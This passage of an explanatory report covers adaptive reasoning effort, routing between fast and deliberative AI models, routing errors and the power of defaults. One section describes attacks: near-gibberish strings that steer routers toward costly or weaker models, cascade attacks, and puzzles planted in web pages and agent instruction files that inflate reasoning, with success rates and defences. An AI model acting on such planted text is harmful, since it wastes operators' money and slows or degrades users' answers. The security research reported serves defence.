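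No level, not even max, guarantees reasoning, because the model decides anew on every request whether to reason. When Claude works as an agent, it usually does most of its reasoning on the first request after a user's message, and may skip it on later requests that only process a tool's result. It also tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. In July 2026, Anthropic's guide described Claude as always thinking at extra high and max, but the current version no longer says this. A developer who chooses max so that Claude will reason about every clause of a contract has to check each response's reasoning-token count to see whether it did.

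Google's controls are similar, with fewer levels. Google's *Gemini thinking* covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the generation before Gemini 4. By default, these models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request, within a level that the developer can change. Gemini 3.8 Flash offers low, medium and high, and defaults to medium. Several other models also have a minimal level, which comes close to no reasoning. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Defaults change between versions. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that the default moved from high to medium, and Anthropic has changed the default in Claude Code too.

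Google recommends a minimal or low thinking level for looking up where DeepMind was founded, and the maximum for contest mathematics. This is sensible for a product that handles one kind of request, but a developer whose users ask both kinds has to choose a single level for everyone or build a router to sort the requests.

### Compared with routing between models

A router that moves a conversation between models can change the conversation's tone from one message to the next. In August 2026, OpenAI cited consistency as its reason for bringing ChatGPT's Instant and Thinking modes closer together. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) states that Plus and Pro subscribers would get quick answers and deeper reasoning from the same model. Higher effort should then feel like the model taking more time rather than a switch to another model with its own style. Consistency is a good reason to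 use one model, but it does not show that the model should decide how long to reason. In that update, users set the effort with a slider.

An adaptive model also doesn't need a separate classifier to predict which problems it can solve, because it learns from its own right and wrong answers. Fang and colleagues compared their adaptive model with a router that used another language model to rate each question's difficulty. The adaptive model was more accurate on three of four mathematics tests. Its lead was largest on AIME, where it scored 27.3% and the router scored 16.7%. The router had sent fewer than half of the AIME problems to the reasoning model. On GSM8K, the router scored higher, with 85.9% against 84.2%. Training had also improved the adaptive model's short answers, so better choices about when to reason explain only part of its lead.

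Unlike a router, a single model can also change how much it reasons partway through a task. Claude, for instance, can reason between tool calls. If an agent hits an unfamiliar error during what seemed a routine software update, it can start reasoning at that point. But text that the model reads during the task can also prompt needless reasoning, and an attacker may write such text on purpose.

A model's decision about how long to reason is usually harder to inspect than a router's. An operator can record a router's score for every request, compare the scores with the results and move the threshold. Kim and colleagues did much the same with an open model by reading the probability of the token that skips reasoning and letting the model skip only above a threshold. On MATH500, a threshold of 0.75 let a small DeepSeek model skip reasoning on 62 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy was 83.8%,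 compared with 83.6% when it reasoned on all of them. At 0.70 it skipped reasoning on 155 problems and accuracy fell to 82.2%. However, the probability only weakly predicted whether the answer would be right, and how well it did so varied by test. It also covers only the decision to start reasoning. A model can stop after any of thousands of tokens, so an operator can't explain why it stopped at a given point with a single number.

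Developers can see how many reasoning tokens Claude or Gemini used, but they can't tell from that count how close the model came to choosing a different amount. If Claude answers a tax question without reasoning, the developer can run the question again at a higher effort level and compare the answers, although Claude may skip reasoning again.

Correcting a bad pattern is also more delicate in an adaptive model than in a router, which a provider can retrain without changing the models that write the answers. An adaptive model uses the same network to choose and to answer, so training it on one task can affect the other. Before Fang and colleagues began training their model to choose, they taught it to write both long and short answers, and its accuracy on MATH500 with full reasoning fell from 86.1% to about 83%.

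## When hard questions go to the fast model

A router can under-route a request, sending it to the fast model when it needed the deliberative one, or over-route it, sending it to the deliberative model when the fast one would have been enough. An adaptive model can make the same errors by skipping reasoning it needed or reasoning at length about something trivial.

In the earlier example, over-routing wastes 31.5 cents in waiting and computing, whatever the request is about. The harm from under-routing depends on what a wrong answer leads to, so it has no fixed limit. Over-routing is also easier to notice, because the user sees the wait and whoever pays sees the bill, while a wrong answer from a fast model may look fine.

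According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), most routing methods combine errors and costs into one score, so a wasteful choice and a cheap wrong answer can score the same. Elbakoury and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when a model falls short of a minimum quality, but show that a small penalty may not change the router's choice. In their example, the minimum is 0.950. A cheap model scores 0.949 and costs $0.0006 per request, while an expensive one scores 0.950 and costs $0.015. A penalty of $2 per unit of quality adds only $0.002 to the cheap model's cost, so the router still picks it. Where the minimum really matters, they recommend a fixed rule instead.

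### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are hard. The router sends 80 of these to the slow model, along with 90 of the 900 easy ones. The slow model runs 170 times, and 53% of those runs are unnecessary. This share is high even though the router wrongly sends only a tenth of the easy requests to the slow model, because there are nine times as many easy requests as hard ones.

The router also sends 20 hard requests to the fast model by mistake. If the fast model gets 40% of hard requests right and the slow model gets 85%, the fast model answers 8 of the 20 correctly, while the slow model would have answered 17 correctly. These routing mistakes therefore add 9 wrong answers.

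This router makes the right choice for 890 of the 1,000 requests. A router that sent everything to the fast model would make the right choice for 900 but miss every hard request. Training a router only to maximize correct choices can therefore teach it never to escalate.

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained three routers to choose among four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, all with reasoning switched off. The smallest model was the right choice for about 79% of the training questions, and all three routers learned to pick it almost every time. On 3,000 test questions, one router chose too small a model 621 times and too large a model once. It did no worse when the researchers replaced its information about each question with random numbers, so the imbalance in the training data was enough to explain why it favored the smallest model.

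Routing hurt accuracy most on medical exam questions, where the router scored 39.2% and the largest model scored 83.3%. One question was about which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should receive. The smallest model answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly. A router trained with more weight on rarer cases recognised 55% of the questions that needed the largest model, but chose the right model for only 41.6% of questions overall.

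Routers can also escalate too much, like those that overused the most expensive model in the test by Lai and colleagues. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) tested ways of choosing how models should work together on a problem, and found that reducing one error increased the other. A simple rule with one choice for each tier of problems escalated too little on 27.4% of them and too much on 12.5%. A language model acting as the router escalated too little on 18.0% and too much on 33.3%. It solved 73.8% of the problems, compared with 65.0% for the rule, but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

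### Why a hard request can look easy

Short or casual wording can hide difficulty. A good answer to "can i just stop taking these" depends on the drug, the dose and how long the person has taken it. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) tested a router that treats longer text as harder. Koul gave it 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. Learners often leave out small words such as articles, which makes their sentences shorter. The router sent 1,272 of the originals to a weaker model than their corrections and 474 to a stronger one. It showed the same tendency with questions in African American English and Indian English.

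About 95% of the learners' sentences went to the same level as their corrected versions, and Koul found no significant loss of accuracy from routing. The models were a bigger problem. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the standard English questions correctly, but only 52.3% of the same questions in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. Routers that use more than length also seem to cope better with changes in wording. In *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases lowered the accuracy of four routers by about one percentage point on average.

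Routers can also rely on a request's topic or appearance. In an example from *VDAR-Router* (2026), a nearest-neighbour router matched a mathematics problem with past problems that used the same kind of notation but did not necessarily need the same reasoning. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave three open-source routers very simple programming and arithmetic problems that a small model could answer as well as the stronger GPT-4o. The routers sent at least 92% of these problems to GPT-4o, but only 20% to 55% of a set of writing requests. Such a router may therefore send a request for a delicate letter of condolence to the weaker model.

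The text of a request may also fail to show the stakes, as with the ibuprofen question. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) rated the consequences of a bad fix for 300 real software bugs on three levels, from a cosmetic fault to serious harm such as corrupted data. The ratings had almost no correlation with difficulty (between −0.11 and +0.05), and five reasoning models did not reliably reason more when the consequences were worse.

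In this case, however, the text contained clues, because a bug report usually describes what has gone wrong, whereas the ibuprofen question does not reveal who is asking. A small model that read only the bug reports recognised 39 of the 44 most serious cases and put the other five in the middle category, though more than half of its "serious" ratings were false alarms. Even so, giving extra computing to the bugs it rated most serious raised the success rate on serious bugs to 51.1%, from 19.4% when bugs were chosen at random. Overall success did not change, so success on less serious bugs fell.

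Difficulty may emerge only late in a conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who describes COVID symptoms and later asks "what should I eat?" Read alone, the question looks like a request for a recipe. In a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, 58.7% of the tested messages depended on context, meaning that removing the earlier conversation lowered the answer's score by at least three points out of ten. For these, a router that saw only the latest message was the worst at predicting answer quality. But when a router sees the whole conversation, a long block of code can drown out a short, unrelated follow-up.

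Switching to the deliberative model late in a conversation can also be expensive. If a separate fast model has handled the conversation so far, the deliberative model has no stored text to reuse and must process the whole conversation at full price. In one price list that Xue and colleagues cite, reused text costs 90% less.

Routers also do worse on unfamiliar requests, especially ones harder than those in their training data. In *LLM Router* (2026), a router trained on science and engineering questions lost only 0.74 percentage points of accuracy on the humanities and social sciences. But removing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from the training data lowered accuracy by 11.43 points.

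A good average can hide a complete failure on one kind of request. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but fails on the other 1%, which are all the questions about a certain type of drug interaction. If the expensive model is always right, a router can reach 99% of its quality by sending every request to the cheap one. They warn that the same can happen to speakers of a minority language, and suggest setting a separate minimum quality for each group of requests.

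Finally, the operator may tighten the threshold to save money. The table extends the worked example with two other thresholds, again with illustrative figures.

| | Tighter | Original | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests sent to the slow model | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Easy requests sent to the slow model | 40 | 90 | 250 |
| Total slow runs | 100 | 170 | 345 |
| Share of slow runs that are unnecessary | 40% | 53% | 72% |
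| Wrong answers added by misses | 18 | 9 | about 2 |

The tighter threshold doubles the number of wrong answers the router adds, even though the router looks more efficient because it makes 41% fewer slow runs and a smaller share of them are unnecessary. At 31.5 cents per slow run, the change saves about $22, which is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth less than about $2.45.

### Tests of commercial routers

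In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. They compared each setting with a random choice between the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and the much more expensive Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. No router beat the random choice, and the worst scored 10.5 percentage points lower. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between a question's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model never exceeded 0.20. In five settings, questions that needed long answers tended to go to cheaper models, although those questions were usually harder.

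Wang and colleagues blame the usual way of judging routers, which rewards accuracy and low cost. They use a standard formula from educational testing for the chance of a right answer:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))

Take a strong model with ability θ = 2 and a weak one with θ = 0. On a question of difficulty d = 1, the strong model has a 73% chance of being right and the weak one has a 27% chance, so escalating to the strong model gains 46 percentage points. At d = 5, the chances are about 5% and 1%, and escalating gains only 4 points. A router designed to maximize right answers per dollar will therefore leave the hardest questions with the weak model.

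It is debatable whether this counts as under-routing, because if the deliberative model would fail too, using it only adds delay and cost. Wang and colleagues argue that users would still want the stronger model to try, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement. Their case is stronger when a partly right answer is useful, as with a draft contract, than when only a fully correct answer will do.

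The harm from under-routing also depends on how good the fast model is. Opus 5 beat Gemini 3.7 Flash by only 1.6 percentage points overall and by 7.2 points on hard questions, with a margin of error of 7.6. Wang and colleagues' router was better at recognising hard questions, but it was no more accurate than choosing randomly between these two models. If the gap in the worked example were 7.2 points instead of 45, the 20 misses would add one or two wrong answers rather than nine. The gap can be much larger when the fast option does not reason at all, as in the AIME 2026 test described earlier.

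### The launch of GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the automatic switching between its fast and deliberative models failed on the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). His statement suggests that requests meant for the deliberative model went to the fast one, but he did not say how many.

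Altman said that, besides repairing the switcher, OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", or threshold, so that users would get the right model more often. He also promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to request reasoning manually.

The complaints that followed are poor evidence of how much harm the fault did. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that developers complained of worse performance and that some users suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. But users were also upset about losing older models, and one executive Goldman interviewed blamed the disappointment on GPT-5 being too small an advance. The fault also affected many people at once, whereas a threshold set slightly too high would cause the same kind of error in a small share of conversations and probably lead to no public outcry.

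### Whether users notice

Users can notice that a hard question went to the fast model when they can check the answer, for example by running a program. Otherwise they have little evidence of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* claims that most users don't even know that models differ in capability, but it cites no survey.

Users who notice a poor answer may blame themselves. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, three participants sometimes responded to poor results by improving their prompts instead of blaming the model. One compared a person who is unhappy after "lazy prompting" to a bad driver who blames the car. If a router has picked the wrong model, a user who blames their prompt may spend several messages rewriting a question that was already clear.

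A quick answer may make a model seem more capable. *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a pilot study in which people sometimes found a smaller model at least as intelligent as a larger one when the smaller model replied faster or more sociably. The pilot had only 15 participants and used models from different families, so it is weak evidence.

Confident writing can also mislead an automatic judge. Garg and Sagtani used a language model to grade the medical exam answers. It rated 88.8% of the largest model's answers fully correct, but only 83.3% matched the answer key. They found that it gave credit for confident, well-structured medical prose even when the final choice was wrong. A patient would probably find the error even harder to spot.

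### What helps

A system can check the fast model's answer before showing it, as a cascade does. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* tests a check based on the model's confidence, measured as the gap in probability between its two most likely answers. The system sent a larger model the half of the questions with the smallest gaps. Compared with sending a random half, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points in reading comprehension and 2.5 to 5.6 points in sorting texts by topic.

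On questions that required knowledge and reasoning, however, the check was little better than chance because the small models were often confident and wrong. Its escalation rate also differed by up to 30 percentage points across English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Giving each language the same share of escalations removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so a stronger model might judge its own answers better.

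Another option is to send a request to the slow model after the fast model fails. This works well when failure is obvious, as when a program does not pass its tests. In the worked example, the fast model gets 12 of the 20 missed requests wrong. If tests expose half of these failures, and the slow model can solve everything the fast one can, rerunning those six requests on the slow model would fix four or five of them. For a question about a rash or a lease, there is no visible failure, so a rerun depends on the user doubting the answer.

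The deliberative model may also carry over the first model's mistakes. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that changing models during a conversation significantly improved or worsened results in 22% of the pairings on one test and 25% on another. On the first test, the new model sometimes relied on earlier answers instead of returning to the source text. It may therefore be safer to give the deliberative model the original question without the failed answer, at least when the rest of the conversation is not needed.

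Garg and Sagtani recommend sending all medical and other knowledge-heavy questions to a stronger model by default. This suits routers, which recognise topics more reliably than difficulty. The default would have helped with the question about the infant's supplement, but it would also send many simple medical questions to the slower model.

Showing which model replied gives users a reason to try again when an answer seems doubtful, if they have a control for it. Users can't tell much from the label about whether a particular answer is wrong. In the worked example, the fast model would be named on 830 of the 1,000 answers, and only 20 of those requests needed the slow one. A user who reran every fast answer would wait unnecessarily 810 times. The label is more useful to someone who already has a reason to check, such as the man with the ibuprofen.

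## Attempts to steer the router

A router bases its decision on text, so anyone who can write some of that text can try to influence the decision. The requests in the previous section were misrouted by accident, but people can also make a request look hard or easy on purpose.

A router is often easier to manipulate than the models behind it. It must cost far less to run than the strong model, so it is usually a small classifier, and an attacker only has to push one score across a threshold. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues put short strings of near-gibberish in front of ordinary questions. The models mostly ignored the gibberish and answered the questions, but the routers rated the questions as more difficult.

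### Who gains

A user might attack the router to get the strong model at the weak model's price. For example, an app might charge 1 cent per question because its router sends most questions to a cheap model. If a call to the strong model costs 5 cents, a user who can trigger that call every time gets 5 cents of computing for 1 cent.

Someone waiting at a screen has limited reason to steer the router toward slow answers, because they lose time even if they don't pay for the computing. In the earlier example, the slow answer costs 28.5 cents in waiting and 3 cents in computing. A user who doesn't pay for the computing should want the slow answer when a right answer is worth more than about $1.43. Including the computing raises that threshold to $1.58, so the user wants a slow answer that isn't worth its total cost only when a right answer is worth between those two amounts. But a program that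 sends thousands of questions overnight loses nothing by waiting. If its owner doesn't pay for the computing either, they want the slow answer whenever it is any better, even when a right answer is worth less than the 15 cents that would justify the computing.

An outsider may instead want to run up a company's bill, for example by flooding its public chat window with requests that all go to the strong model. Such a flood can also harm other customers. In load tests that Elbakoury and colleagues describe, sending more simultaneous requests than the system could handle caused 26 failed model calls in 151 attempts. If the last model in a cascade failed, the cascade could also return an answer it had already rejected.

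An attacker might also want to make a company's answers worse. This usually requires tampering with other people's requests, for instance by intercepting them. An attacker who can do that could change the question instead, so this threat seems less likely than the other two. However, a switch to a weaker model would be harder to notice than a changed question. Steering can also send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards.

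### How well it works

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four open-source routers that Ong and colleagues published, including the win predictor described earlier. They set each router's threshold so that about half of ordinary requests would go to the strong model, then added the same ten-token string to every request.

Strings developed with access to the router moved an average of 93.9% of the weak model's requests to the strong one. Strings developed on a different router, without access to the target, moved 70.2%. The second figure varied widely with the pair of routers, from 16% to 82% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Very few requests moved from the strong model to the weak one. Producing a string took at most about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and the same string worked on many different questions.

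The added text did little harm to the answers. When GPT-4 was the strong model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, because GPT-4 was much better at it than the weak model. When the two models were about equally good, accuracy hardly changed, so the attacker gained little, though the operator still paid more.

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 of their strings on commercial routers, using 72 open-ended questions.

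| Router | Share sent to the strong model before | Effect of the added text | Cost of the 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79% to 91% of the rest | Rose from $0.13 to $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15% to 21% of the rest | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 strings moved all of the rest, 31 moved none | Rose from $0.03 to $0.25 when all moved |

An attacker had little to gain from steering NotDiamond, since it already sent most questions to the strong model. It was also harder to steer in a second test, where it had sent only 54% of questions to the strong model and the strings moved 13% to 16% of the rest. These services have probably changed since then, but *Route to Rome Attack* (2026) also reports a significant rise in calls to expensive models on commercial routers.

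*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks by whether they aim to raise costs, lower quality or get around safeguards. The researchers tested the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model. The table shows the range across the routers for school mathematics problems.

| What the attacker knows | Requests moved to the strong model | Requests moved to the weak model |
|---|---|---|
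| The router's scores | 86% to 99% | 10% to 95% |
| Nothing about the router | 41% to 90% | 18% to 77% |

Getting the router to send requests to the weak model was generally harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because strange text makes any request look more complex. On some tests, strings meant to send requests to the weak model sent more of them to the strong one. On the most vulnerable router, though, the attack cut accuracy from 38% to 15%, close to the 14% that the weak model scored alone.

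Cascades are also vulnerable. An attacker can trigger a call to the strong model by making the first model less sure of its answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, do this with altered images. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked the first model and the checker together in 33 cascades. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by 84.6%, token costs rose by 148.9% and running time rose by 108.9%.

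### Planted text that prolongs reasoning

An attacker can also make a model waste computation without changing which model answers. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid demanding puzzles in web pages, code repositories and other material that a model reads while answering someone else's question. The model works on the puzzle in its reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual. The attacker needs no account and never contacts the user.

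The table gives average reasoning tokens per request. FreshQA and SQuAD are sets of factual questions, and the last three rows cover coding agents reading a planted instruction file.

| Model or agent | Without planted text | With planted text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| OpenAI o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| GPT-5, SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20 times |
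| Codex | 186 | 795 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Code | 225 | 622 | 2.8 times |
| OpenCode | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 times |

The 46-fold increase is so large partly because o1 needed so little reasoning for the SQuAD questions. The planted text added about 7,000 tokens in each of o1's two tests. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure time, but at 100 tokens a second, the extra reasoning on SQuAD would take about 73 seconds. At the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.2, it would cost about 29 cents.

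The answers give the user little reason to be suspicious. On SQuAD, o1 still answered every question correctly, and the coding agents passed all their tests. The user would notice only the delay. If they pay a flat fee, the company that runs the application pays the bill.

Newer models are not more resistant to the attack. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens on FreshQA without the attack, but under attack GPT-5 used about 3,600 and o3-mini about 2,200. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to text in a robot's surroundings, where delay could matter more than cost because a robot may have to react in time.

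### Filtering suspicious requests

A filter can check requests for manipulation before they reach the router. It has to use little compute, because a filter that used as much as the strong model would cancel the savings from routing.

The simplest filter measures perplexity, or how poorly a small language model predicts the text. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, it caught 97% of manipulated requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. They then generated strings that read more like ordinary text, and the filter caught none of them. These strings succeeded less often, but still worked in most cases. Taking a majority vote among several routers did not help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, at least 99% of attacks still got through, because text that steered one router usually steered the others.

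Zhang and colleagues' own filter, also called RerouteGuard, compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest manipulation. This takes about 0.009 seconds. On four sets of questions, the filter correctly classified 99% to 100% of normal and manipulated requests. A version without the comparisons wrongly flagged over 85% of ordinary exam and mathematics questions.

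These results are impressive, but the filter had trained on strings made by the same three methods as the test strings, so a new method might get past it more often. When attackers had full access to the router and adapted their text to the filter, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded. Attackers who could see only the scores of the router and the filter failed every time, so providers have a good reason to keep the filter's internal workings private.

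False alarms are a bigger problem in everyday use. The paper reports an average rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another, and the filter wrongly flagged about 4% of hard questions. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and 100 are hard, a filter with a 2.5% false-alarm rate on the easy ones would block about 26 honest requests, including four hard questions, to stop that attack. Sending flagged requests to the weak model instead of blocking them would be less disruptive, but the four hard questions would still go to the wrong model.

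Planted puzzles are harder to filter because they look like ordinary text. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source safety filters, and none flagged the puzzles. When the puzzle was woven into the subject of the page, having another model remove irrelevant material stopped the extra reasoning but roughly halved accuracy. Paraphrasing the material worked better, removing most or all of the extra reasoning while accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues call these defences largely ineffective. That seems to understate how well paraphrasing worked, though few companies would accept the loss of accuracy.

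### Routing on trusted information

Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing requests based on information that the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's account tier. For example, a tax program can label every request from its deductions page as a tax question, whatever the user types, so added text can't change the route.

Ignoring the text of a request may reduce accuracy less than it seems, since a fixed table of task types did well in Lee's test. But the approach only works in applications where the user's task is known. A general chatbot receives both tax questions and requests for birthday poems, and a customer's account tier doesn't indicate how hard either one is. A router that ignores the text also couldn't adjust if the man with the ibuprofen explained that he was about to take it.

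A less drastic option is to redesign the router so that added text has less effect. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) tests this for a router that chooses among AI agents. Added text raised an attacker's success rate from 64% to over 86% on a standard router. On the redesigned router, the rate was 55% without added text and never rose above 63% with it.

Kumar and colleagues suggest defending against planted text by setting the effort level from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside material. They did not test this. It would work well for "what year did this happen?" but badly for "is this contract fair?", because most of the difficulty there is in the contract.

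Elbakoury and colleagues warn that if a router learns from its own traffic, an attacker could also send requests designed to distort its later training data. They report no case of this, but the GPT-5 router learned partly from users switching models, and a large group of fake accounts could produce misleading switches.

### Spending caps

A cap on each account's slow answers limits the damage even if the provider can't detect steering. If an account can get 20 slow answers a day at 3 cents each, a user who fools the router every time costs the provider at most 60 cents a day. If the user would have reached the cap anyway, steering only changes which of their requests get the slow model.

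Shafran and colleagues discuss a related defence, in which the router adjusts each user's threshold to keep their share of strong-model calls steady. They point out that it would work poorly until the router had seen enough of a user's requests, and that some honest users have unusually hard questions. An attacker could also keep opening new accounts. With 1,000 free accounts, the 60 cents becomes $600 a day, so caps work best when accounts cost money or are hard to create.

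Account caps help much less against planted text, because the waste is charged to honest users' accounts. A researcher whose assistant reads 20 pages containing such text could use up a day's allowance without doing anything wrong. A cap on each response would limit the waste more directly, but if the model reaches the cap while still working on a planted puzzle, the user may get no answer.

### Honest requests for more thought

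A user who writes "think hard about this" is also trying to influence the router, but this is not an attack. The user is openly stating a preference, which OpenAI designed the GPT-5 router to take into account, whereas the strings in these experiments work by making the router misjudge the question. The same phrase in a web page that the model reads is not the user's preference, and a system that tracks the source of each piece of text can ignore it.

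Telling a router in plain words to treat a question as complex does not reliably get the question sent to the strong model. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions, and most did poorly. On school mathematics, all four made the win predictor send every question to the weak model, though on open-ended questions they made another of the routers send every question to the strong one. A provider that wants to let users ask for the strong model in words therefore has to train the router to recognise such requests, and check that they don't have the opposite effect.

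Even then, the phrase can lose its value if too many people use it. Suppose a provider has the capacity for slow answers to 200 of every 1,000 requests. If 50 requests include the phrase and the router gives them all slow answers, 150 slow answers remain for other requests that look hard. If 190 include it, only ten remain for everyone else, including people with hard questions who don't know the phrase works.

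A plain setting, such as ChatGPT's slider, removes much of users' reason to trick the router with gibberish, since they can select High instead. They still have a reason to trick it if selected reasoning counts against an allowance and automatic reasoning doesn't, or if their plan leaves out the level they want. The setting also doesn't stop an outsider who wants to run up the bill, since they can select the highest level themselves.

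The provider can close the first of these gaps by counting all extra reasoning against the allowance, no matter what triggered it. Tricking the router would then save users nothing, but honest users would also use up their allowance on reasoning they never asked for, including reasoning the router triggered by mistake.

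## How strongly defaults shape what people choose

A control such as ChatGPT's slider gives users a say over reasoning only if they move it. Many people leave settings as they find them, so whoever picks the default may decide how much reasoning most requests get. Most of the research on defaults has studied pensions, organ donation and search engines.

### Why people keep the default

Psychologists usually give three explanations, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call ease, endorsement and endowment.

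Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it, which involves finding the control and working out whether the alternative is better. The law can add to that effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarized statement.

Endorsement means people read the default as advice. A new employee whose pension contribution starts at 3% may assume someone competent chose that figure. Defaults have less effect on people who doubt the motives of whoever set them.

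Because of the endowment effect, people treat the default as something they already have and judge any change as a gain or loss from it. Losses usually weigh more than equal gains, so people tend to keep the default. Suppose a user values the extra accuracy of a slow answer at 40 cents and the time saved by a fast one at 30 cents, but feels losses twice as strongly as gains. This user will keep whichever setting they start with. If slow answers are the default, switching gains 30 cents of time but loses accuracy that feels like 80 cents. If fast answers are the default, switching gains 40 cents of accuracy but loses time that feels like 60 cents.

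A provider that wants people to choose for themselves needs to know why they keep the default. Moving the control closer to the message box makes the setting easier to change, but does nothing for a user who takes the default as a recommendation.

### Pensions and organ donation

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), the best-known pension study, examined an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace savings plan. The company had previously let employees sign up themselves, and it still let them opt out. Participation among new hires more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

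Many of the new participants also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. This is stronger evidence of a default effect than the rise in participation, which could partly reflect people who had always meant to join. Madrian and Shea attribute the effect to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, they warn that automatic enrolment might lower total savings after a few years, compared with a plan that makes employees decide for themselves.

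In 2003, Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries with opposite default rules for organ donation. In the four countries where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had registered. Where the law presumed consent unless people objected, the effective consent rate was between 86% and almost 100%. The Netherlands, which required registration, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its rate did not change.

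Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a state with a new donation rule. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, and when people had to choose without a default, 79% did. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from the default of not donating, because the default of donating produced almost the same result as having no default.

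Consent rates are a much weaker guide to how many organs become available. *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement* (Healy, 2008) criticises a popular presentation of the country chart as misleading on this point. Johnson and Goldstein themselves estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, after adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant facilities. That is a rise of about 16%, while consent rates in the two groups of countries differed by at least 58 percentage points.

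One reason is that a presumed-consent rule counts people who never made a decision. Families may still refuse, doctors may hesitate to rely on the rule, and an organ may not match anyone who needs it. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one influence among many and stresses investment in the hospital services that recover organs. Choosing to register does seem to matter. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures showing recovery rates 32 to 44 percentage points higher for registered potential donors than for unregistered ones, though people who register may also have more willing families.

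### The dispute over the average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from studies that compared opposite defaults, covering 73,675 people, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. When people chose between two options, making one the default instead of the other raised the share choosing it by about 27 percentage points. Because this figure compares opposite defaults, it overstates how far either one moves people from what they would choose if asked.

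The results also varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and tended to be smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment.

Two trained raters also judged how far each default relied on ease, endorsement and endowment. Defaults worked better when they looked like advice or like the status quo, but ease ratings did not measurably predict how well a default worked. This is weak evidence that ease doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) compared six kinds of changes that make a choice easier or harder. It found that changes to effort had the largest effect, at 0.52 standard deviations compared with 0.28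 overall.

A default is a kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish trials that worked, which inflates averages of published results. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that tries to correct for this. The table gives average effects in standard deviations.

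| Type of nudge | Unadjusted | Adjusted, all results | Adjusted, most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
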